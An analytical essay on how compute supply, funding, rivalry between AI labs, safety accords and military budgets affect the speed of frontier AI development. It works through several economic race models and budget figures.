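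Anthropic's bills will rise as suppliers deliver the capacity it has contracted for. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest contracts will then cost an average of $103 billion a year, about one and a half times its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue therefore needs to keep growing, though it could grow much more slowly than it has been.

Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for about 80% of the compute commitments in an earlier draft of its prospectus, whether or not it uses the capacity. Researchers can use whatever customers don't need, so a year of weak revenue could speed up research by leaving more compute for experiments, as long as Anthropic stays solvent.

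But a signed contract doesn't guarantee compute. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have to borrow before they can build. Anthropic warns that if these suppliers lose access to funding, capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive, according to Shetti and Basil in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would probably slow down soon. Investors don't know how much a vastly larger stock of chips would earn, so they would rather scale up in steps and look at the returns before paying for the next one. Each step also takes longer to build than the last, because larger purchases run into new constraints:

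| What has to happen | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

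Together, these estimates imply that lead time grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. These numbers are rough. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI acknowledges that each tenfold increase could add as little as four months.

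So far the slowdown hasn't come. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's figure, Epoch AI reports. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. One reason is that investors paid for the next step before seeing returns, as the loans to Anthropic show. Another is that labs avoided the queue by taking over existing compute, which can have a short lead time even at a scale where building would take years. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which was already running and has the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

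Delays do show up elsewhere. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. In New Mexico, Oracle invoked a contract clause meant for events outside its control because power supplies were late. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that it, too, had less capacity on the way than it needed.

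Fifteen months is also a short time to test an argument about the next decade. No lab has yet installed $300 billion worth of compute, the scale at which Epoch AI expects new chip factories to become the constraint. The prediction may still come true, especially now that lenders have started to ask about returns.

Lead times also delay the effect of any change in incentives. Labs and cloud companies have already ordered much of the compute that will arrive in 2027, so a jump or slump in AI revenue today would mostly affect compute arriving in 2028 or later.

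### Chips, memory and power

Manufacturers have reasons not to build as fast as labs would like. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were asking for more. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory and couldn't keep it about 80% busy. Makers of gas turbines, which power many new data centres, are similarly cautious because their industry barely grew for a decade.

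The incentive therefore weakens as it moves down the supply chain. A lab that gets twice as many chips might win the market, while a turbine maker that doubles its output earns some extra profit and may have an empty factory if the boom ends. Broadcom's guarantees protect lenders who finance chips, but not the companies that have to build factories.

Memory, which AI chips need a lot of, is also in short supply, and Heim says manufacturers lack the clean rooms to make more. In April 2026 Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, and its profit margin had reached a record 72%, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). With the factories full, bidding more mainly affects who gets the memory. AI companies can still gain by outbidding phone makers, so Heim expects phones to become more expensive. High margins encourage manufacturers to expand, but expansion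 takes years.

Power may be the hardest constraint to judge, because it varies so much from place to place. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI companies would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Land is easy to find, but few sites have permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic and Fluidstack avoided this problem by working with several developers who already had such sites. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator told the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres.

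Customers have already noticed the shortage. In March 2026 some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models ran through a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Heim thinks labs currently prefer such limits to higher prices because the limits give everybody at least some access.

### How much compute is left to take over

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic probably had over a million. The world had the equivalent of about 16 million in operation if a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI puts the two labs' combined share at 15–20%, and stresses that this is a tentative estimate.

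Its illustration of how long the headroom could last starts from 20%. The labs' compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The result depends heavily on how fast the world's compute grows. The last column below uses 2.5-fold growth, the rate at which sales of AI compute have been rising since 2024.

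| Years from the start | Share if world compute triples each year | Share if it grows 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100% (impossible) |
| 5 | 84% | |

In Epoch AI's version, the two labs have roughly 80% of the world's compute after five years. If the world's compute grew more slowly, they would reach that share in three years, around the end of 2028.

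Neither column is a forecast, because the current users of the other 80% won't simply give it up. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. They use much of it for their own frontier labs or for the very profitable work of selecting which posts and advertisements people see. Other companies use AI chips to run smaller language models, generate video or do research in biology. The labs could take over the least valuable uses first, but each further percentage point would probably cost more, so their share may level off well before 80%.

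Frontier labs as a group also have less headroom. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab together probably had a little under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they had 45% and each lab's compute grew a third faster than the world's, they would hold all of it in less than three years.

### When the headroom runs out

After that, frontier labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If chips improve by 30% a year, world spending would have to grow 4 / 1.3 = 3.1-fold each year to keep quadrupling compute. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

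Forecasters expect spending growth to slow sharply after 2027. ICICI Bank Research forecasts that the capital expenditure of five hyperscalers will rise from $729 billion in 2026 to $1.07 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.17 and $1.22 trillion through 2030. Such forecasts have been much too low before. Analysts' average estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Reuters' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Still, a plateau in spending around 2028 would be badly timed, because the headroom may be running low by then and lenders are already nervous about those years.

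The world's stock of compute would keep growing even if spending froze. Suppose the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that 60% of it is less than a year old. Spending then stays flat, but each year's purchases still add 30% more compute than the previous year's. If no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. After three years it is about four times as large, compared with almost sixteen times on the old trend. If 30% of the stock goes out of use each year, it is still about 2.75 times as large after three years.

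Labs could also shift compute from customers to research. Heim mentions reports that about 60% of labs' compute already goes to research and development, so moving the rest would give a one-time increase of two thirds in research compute. That would leave no compute to serve customers, so a smaller shift is more realistic.

Better methods would keep improving the models too, though probably more slowly than if compute for experiments were still quadrupling. AI systems that do research could make up part of the difference by choosing experiments better.

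## Estimating how much rivalry adds

A lab with no rivals would still want better models, because customers would pay for them, but it could develop them more slowly. The race effect is the extra speed that comes from wanting to beat a rival. It is hard to observe because we have no single-lab AI industry to compare with ours. Most estimates therefore come from models of contests, and they depend heavily on what each model leaves out.

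### A contest for a fixed prize

The simplest model works like a raffle. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, so a firm that buys a quarter of the tickets wins a quarter of the time. If the prize is V, a firm that spends x when total spending is X expects to make

V × x / X − x

Each firm keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. With N identical firms, each then spends

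(N − 1)V / N²

For a prize of $100 billion, this gives:

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Profit left for all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $100 billion |
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $10 billion |

The first rival makes by far the biggest difference. Going from five firms to ten adds only $10 billion to total spending. Once there are a few firms, the size of the prize matters more than the number of firms, because total spending is proportional to the prize.

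The raffle exaggerates the race effect because its $100 billion prize exists whatever anyone does. A lone firm can collect it by buying one ticket, but a lone AI lab would have to build the product first.

### Patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) added the timing of the breakthrough to the contest model. Each firm pays for its research upfront, and the amount determines its chance of a breakthrough in any given month. The first firm to succeed takes the prize. Once there are at least two firms, each additional rival makes the others spend less, but the first breakthrough still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Firms also spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores how its progress lowers the others' chances.

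When a rival enters, there is one more lab, and the labs are now racing each other. Comparing rival labs with a single company that owns all the labs separates these two effects. The table makes this comparison for an invented case of Loury's model, in which the chance of a breakthrough rises with the square root of spending and firms discount the future at 10% a year. The prize is set so that a lone lab would expect to take five years to make the breakthrough.

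| Labs | Expected wait with one owner | Expected wait with rival owners | Speed-up from rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | – | – |
| 2 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 2.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 times |

So much of the gain from having five labs would happen even if they cooperated. Rivalry then roughly doubles the speed.

Even this estimate is probably too high for AI in the short run. Loury's model lets firms buy any amount of research at a constant price, but AI labs bid against each other for the same chips, so some of the extra money only raises chip prices. The model also assumes that each firm's chance of success is independent, which makes five attempts much better than one. Frontier labs use similar methods and often work on the same ideas, so a second or third attempt adds less.

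Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research speeds up innovation. The market can do research faster than is best for society while taking too few risks. In their work, however, competition between products already on sale reduced innovation compared with a monopoly.

### Going faster by skipping safety

Labs can also speed up without spending more, by leaving out precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

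How much safety a team gives up depends partly on enmity, e, which measures how much it minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ / (e × n), capped at 1, which is full safety. Danger therefore increases with the number of teams and with enmity.

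Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, the risk of disaster is:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

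Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely, because a team without that information can't react to a close rival. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of only 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because anything safer would let the second team win.

There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

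The model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a race saves. It is still a useful reminder that some of the race effect may not appear in any budget. Its result about information depends heavily on the assumption that teams choose once and can't respond to each other later.

### Gan's estimate in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the race effect in months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

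Each lab picks a research share, the fraction of its compute that goes into making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Research speed grows with the square root of the compute a lab puts into research, and also as better models help with the work.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes each later stage less dangerous, so going slower can reduce the risk.

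The labs also compete for a prize worth half the value of the industry. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

The arrival date T, in months, follows from the research share x:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At a research share of 50%, T is 18 months. To see what happens when a lab halves its share to 25%:

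1. The last bracket is 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83.
2. The square root of 50% / 25% is 1.41, and 1.41 × 1.83 = 2.59.
3. Adding 1 gives 3.59.
4. T is 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 3.59, which is 22.1 months.

Halving research compute therefore delays arrival by only about four months. One reason is that speed scales with the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. The other is that a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

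That makes very long delays hard to achieve. If all three labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint value, they would cut research from 50% of compute to 0.06%, or about 1/800 as much compute at any given date. They would still finish in 69 months, less than four times as long as at 50%.

### Contest or shared hazard?

Racing labs go faster than the common rule prescribes, for two reasons. A lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, which benefits the lab but not the industry as a whole. It also bears only a third of the danger it adds, since each of the other two labs would lose as much as it would.

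These effects together determine how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks in percent. Under the common rule, a month of delay must remove 0.25 points, only because the labs get their money later. Delay also worsens a racing lab's odds of winning, which adds 2.5 points, for a total of 2.75. Because a racing lab counts only a third of the danger, the delay must remove three times that total, or 8.25 points.

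The table shows the effect of removing either reason or both. Gan reports all the figures except the 37 months, which follows from the formula above.

| | Danger a month of delay must remove | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.25 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize contest, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
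| No prize for speed, but each lab counts a third of the danger | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects, so the contest's contribution depends on which is removed first. Gan measures this contribution by the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%. Months are a more relevant measure for the pace of AI. The contest accounts for 37 of the 51 months if removed first and 32 if removed second, or about two thirds on average.

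### How much of this is assumed

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed are both inputs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and sets the strength of the rivalry to whatever value makes three labs choose exactly half. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be for labs facing a 75% chance of catastrophe to go this fast, not whether it is that strong.

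Perhaps the people running labs don't believe the 75% figure. Gan also tries 25%, which lowers the contest's average share of the gap in risk from 65% to 44%. With the research shares Gan reports for this case, the formula gives 48 months under the common rule and 33 months without a contest. Below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push labs past 50% research without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%. If the people running labs would give similar estimates for a full-speed takeoff, this model gives no reason to think the prize contest is what makes them hurry.

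The treatment of compute creates errors in both directions. Gan's labs get the same chips whether they race or not, while real labs raise money partly by telling investors that they can beat their rivals, so this omission makes the race effect too small. But Gan's labs also gain nothing from serving current customers, so they lose nothing by moving that compute to research. This makes the race effect too large, because a real lab that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money, which limits how hard it can race.

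The number of labs has a large effect in the model. Two labs would take 27.7 months, three would take 18, and four or five would take 14.6, because with four labs each already puts everything except the fixed safety share into research. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own hazard, rivalry is strongest with three labs, and adding more may not speed up research.

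Gan's work follows *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026). As Gan describes it, they hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more firms shifts them toward speed. The assumption of fixed resources may suit the next year or two better, while chips are scarce.

### Could labs slow down together?

One lab can do little to slow the race alone. If a single lab in Gan's model cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The formula then puts their arrival at 20 months, only two months later than before. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

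Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because the two firms in their model can watch each other and respond. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety improves at a steady rate that is slower than full speed, and risk appears only when the more capable firm's capability gets ahead of safety.

The result depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead of safety. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, racing is unstable because at least one firm would do better by changing course, while keeping pace with safety is stable. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, so firms may race only because they expect each other to.

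Suppose two firms' profits would grow 30% a year if both raced, and safety advances at half of full speed. Slowing to the pace of safety would then cut that growth by 15 percentage points. Even if the firms decided jointly, they would race unless racing brought a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 15% a year. If they think the risk is lower, a failure to cooperate isn't the reason for their speed, and an agreement between them wouldn't slow them down.

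Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting, so the same knowledge lets them punish a rival that speeds up, which reduces the gain from speeding up. AI labs release new models every few months and follow each other closely, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's setting, but the labs' strongest models are often internal and hidden from rivals.

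### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that firms calculate their choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave by pairing participants for a race in which each player chose between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe move advanced the player by 1 step, while an unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

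Unsafe moves raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The risk was proportional to the fraction of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played unsafe about as often as people facing 60%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

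Exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants gave more interesting results. In the fullest model, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. After both players had moved safely, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. People who began with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

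The evidence that players copied their opponents is stronger than the evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the title emphasizes. The effect of position only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves. It also depended on the player's own previous move, as players who were ahead showed no similar tendency to become more careful after an unsafe move.

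The experiment also can't measure the effect of racing, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group without rivals would have shown how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher payoff. Still, the copying result makes part of Fudenberg and Koh's account more believable, because it shows that people respond to a rival's last move. Such responses can sustain a slow pace as well as a fast one.

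### Is racing overstated?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts rated competition between developers or states among the five most severe, and on average gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nothing changes. These ratings don't measure how much competition speeds up AI development, since a race could be dangerous without being much faster than ordinary business.

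The first argument that the race effect is small is that leads are short. Customers switch to a better model within months, so being first wins much less than the whole market. In the raffle, halving the prize halves spending. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29 months.

But a short lead is also easy to lose, which gives a lab a reason to keep improving its models. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) explains a related idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion from its current model and would earn $12 billion from a better one. Without rivals, it gains only $2 billion by improving, but if a rival is about to take all of its customers, it gains the full $12 billion. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so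 it's probably closer to the $12 billion case.

Even a short lead can be valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI have combined revenue of $108 billion a year. If a six-month lead shifted a quarter of their revenue from one to the other over that period, it would be worth $13.5 billion, more than twice the minimum estimate of what Anthropic spent on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The one-quarter share is a guess, but users seem to notice when one lab's models fall behind.

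A better argument for a lower estimate is that labs can easily copy each other's work. According to Gilbert, competition generally strengthens the incentive to invent when inventors can keep others from using their work, and generally weakens it when they can't, because each firm then gets a smaller share of the benefit. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and all of them slow to the 69-month pace. But real labs keep many of their methods secret, and even a delay of a few months before rivals catch up restores some of the incentive to compete.

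If followers gain so much from leaders' work, labs have a reason to wait and let others pay for it. Whether they wait depends on how easily they can overtake. In a 1983 paper, *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that a follower with no way to jump ahead may give up even when it is only slightly behind, which lets the leader relax. If the follower can jump ahead, the race continues. Frontier labs have overtaken each other often enough that none of the leading ones has much reason to give up, so the ease of catching up may keep the race going even though it makes winning less valuable.

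*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that racing encourages opponents to race and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. The argument is about what a sensible actor should do. Labs can race even if it's a mistake, so it is little help in estimating how fast they actually go.

Rivalry probably makes frontier AI develop between 1 and 2 times as fast as it would if one owner controlled all the leading labs. The hypothetical patent race gives 1.6 to 2.1 times, before allowing for scarce chips and similar research. In Gan's model, the prize contest makes development about three times as fast if the chance of catastrophe is 75%, 1.8 times as fast if it is 25%, and no faster if labs think the danger is low. A figure above 2 seems to require lab leaders who see enormous danger and hurry anyway, as some of them have said they do.

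Further rivalry would add less because labs already put over half their compute into research. In Gan's formula, raising that share from 50% to the maximum of 95% saves only 3.4 months out of 18. A fiercer race would matter more if it persuaded investors to pay for more chips, though these would take a year or more to arrive.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the US government had a chance to change these incentives. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies agreed to set up:

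1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, and it sets no penalties. It also doesn't specify an auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who had asked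 for a slowdown, told reporters it was only "a start".

Gan expects the audits to have no effect on speed, because each lab would still gain as much from getting ahead. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. But with less to fear, the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and by the formula they would finish in 15.8 months instead of 18. I wouldn't take this speed-up literally, since those shares leave no compute for customers. A real lab would have to take some of the extra safety compute from research, and failed audits could delay releases.

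The accord might also help indirectly. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and the text allows for the commitments to become law later. If auditors' reports showed how capable each lab's internal models were, rivals would find it harder to build a hidden lead. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need that condition to slow down together. The accord doesn't require companies to publish those reports.

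## Estimating the military incentive

Armed forces want AI to find targets, fly drones through jamming, sort intercepted messages and break into enemy computers. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), and it describes more than $100 billion of that as spending on AI and autonomous systems. Congress has not yet approved this money, and most of it would do little to advance frontier models.

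### Reading a defence budget

A defence ministry can put the same label on a supercomputer, a chatbot licence and a boat full of explosives. To estimate the effect on capability, it helps to sort the money by what it buys:

- Frontier computing means chips that can train or run the best models. It speeds up progress if the people developing such models get to use the chips. Otherwise it competes with them for supply.
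- Adapting commercial models covers licences, secure versions and the software that connects a model to military data. Labs receive some of this money as revenue.
- Research on AI methods can improve models directly, provided the results get out of the military.
- Drones and weapons that happen to use AI consist mostly of motors, airframes and explosives. Their AI is often a small model on a cheap chip.

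The estimate also depends on how many years the money covers, whether two headline figures include the same dollars, and whether a legislature has approved any of it.

### The American request for 2027

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives enough detail to do this sorting:

| What the money buys | Request | How it could reach frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing centres | $46.0 billion | Pays for chips, but for the government's own use |
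| Adapting AI to military work | $9.1 billion | Partly as sales for the labs |
| Research on AI methods | $2.2 billion | Directly, if labs can use the results |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Hardly at all |

The second row includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders combine information and direct attacks.

The department calls its computing plan the AI Arsenal. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* puts the cost at $29.5 billion, for secure data centres at several sites and their first AI chips and supercomputers. The department's $46 billion figure also includes container-sized computers for troops in the field and some contractor-owned computing, which may explain why it is higher. Some of the centres would train models. But the department's main AI service,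 GenAI.mil, runs models from commercial labs, so much of the capacity would probably go to inference.

These sums look smaller when compared with the labs' spending and revenue. The AI Arsenal would cost $29.5 billion, less than the $34.5 billion chip lease that investors arranged for Anthropic alone. The $2.2 billion for research is about what Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in ten weeks of early 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI received all of the $9.1 billion for adapting AI, their combined revenue would rise by about 8%, but other contractors will take much of that money.

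The largest increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon set up in 2025 to develop and buy drones. Its budget would go from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. Nearly all of that is a programme called Drone Dominance, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows how the $53.6 billion would be divided:

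| Part of Drone Dominance | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | $4.5 billion |
| Operators, training and upkeep | $4.3 billion |

So about 8% of the money goes to the part that most resembles AI development. (The $54.0 billion for autonomous systems in the first table includes $39.2 billion of the same programme, so adding the two would count that money twice.)

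The $29.5 billion plan equals about 2% of the $1.5 trillion that cloud companies are forecast to spend in 2027, and the full $46 billion equals only 3%. Adding the whole DAWG request to the $29.5 billion brings the figure to 5.6%, but most of the DAWG money buys no AI compute. If the $46 billion somehow gave frontier developers 3% more compute, and compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, later milestones would arrive about two weeks sooner.

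The effect would be much larger if one lab got the money. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so $46 billion would almost double its compute budget for a year. But the department has asked for computing that the government would mostly own and use itself.

### What Congress has granted

All of the $46 billion and nearly all of the DAWG money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through this procedure. None of the three defence committee bills available in August 2026 included the money, according to *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026). House Republicans proposed a much smaller package with $60 billion for defence. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House adopted that framework by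 two votes, but that the Senate did not vote on a framework before the November elections.

On 12 November Trump urged the Senate to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said Congress was out of time (Defense Daily, *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*).

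Congress could still fund some of it through ordinary spending bills. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion for DAWG, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion. The Senate bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular budget. Munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft, drones and space systems appear to account for about $66 billion of this, based on the committee's summary and MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would leave at most $3 billion for everything else, including the AI Arsenal.

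Neither bill is law, and at the start of December Congress had granted none of the $350 billion. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* gives 11 December as the deadline for avoiding a government shutdown, so another temporary measure is likely.

A late success might not change much next year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, the budget analyst Todd Harrison explains that the DAWG money was meant to last five years, and that the Pentagon could accept $10 billion for the first year without changing its plan much. The Pentagon is also slow to commit reconciliation money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes it for having committed only half of the previous package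 to contracts and other obligations almost a year after Congress passed it.

### When military money set the pace

Armed forces once mattered far more to computing than they do now. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, two air force projects, the SAGE air-defence network and the guidance system of the B-52 bomber, brought IBM more than half of its computer revenue in the 1950s. The military bought essentially all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to just over $2 and the military share to 37%. The Pentagon bought these circuits when they were too expensive for almost anyone else, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply enough for civilians.

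AI research also depended on military funding. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, supported the leading American AI laboratories with few conditions. In 1969 Congress required military research to have a direct link to a military function, and in the mid-1970s DARPA ended a large speech-recognition programme after disappointing results. These decisions helped cause the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations. Britain had its own AI winter after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report in 1973, but most of the funding there was civilian.

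DARPA renewed its investment in AI in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, partly because Japan had announced a national project to build intelligent computers. The programme funded chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and set three military goals to drive their development: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the cost at about $1 billion over ten years. The programme improved computers but didn't produce the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for, and in 1987 a new DARPA office director cut AI funding sharply. The cuts worsened the second AI winter but weren't its only cause. The commercial market for specialised AI computers collapsed around the same time because ordinary workstations had become good enough to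 replace them.

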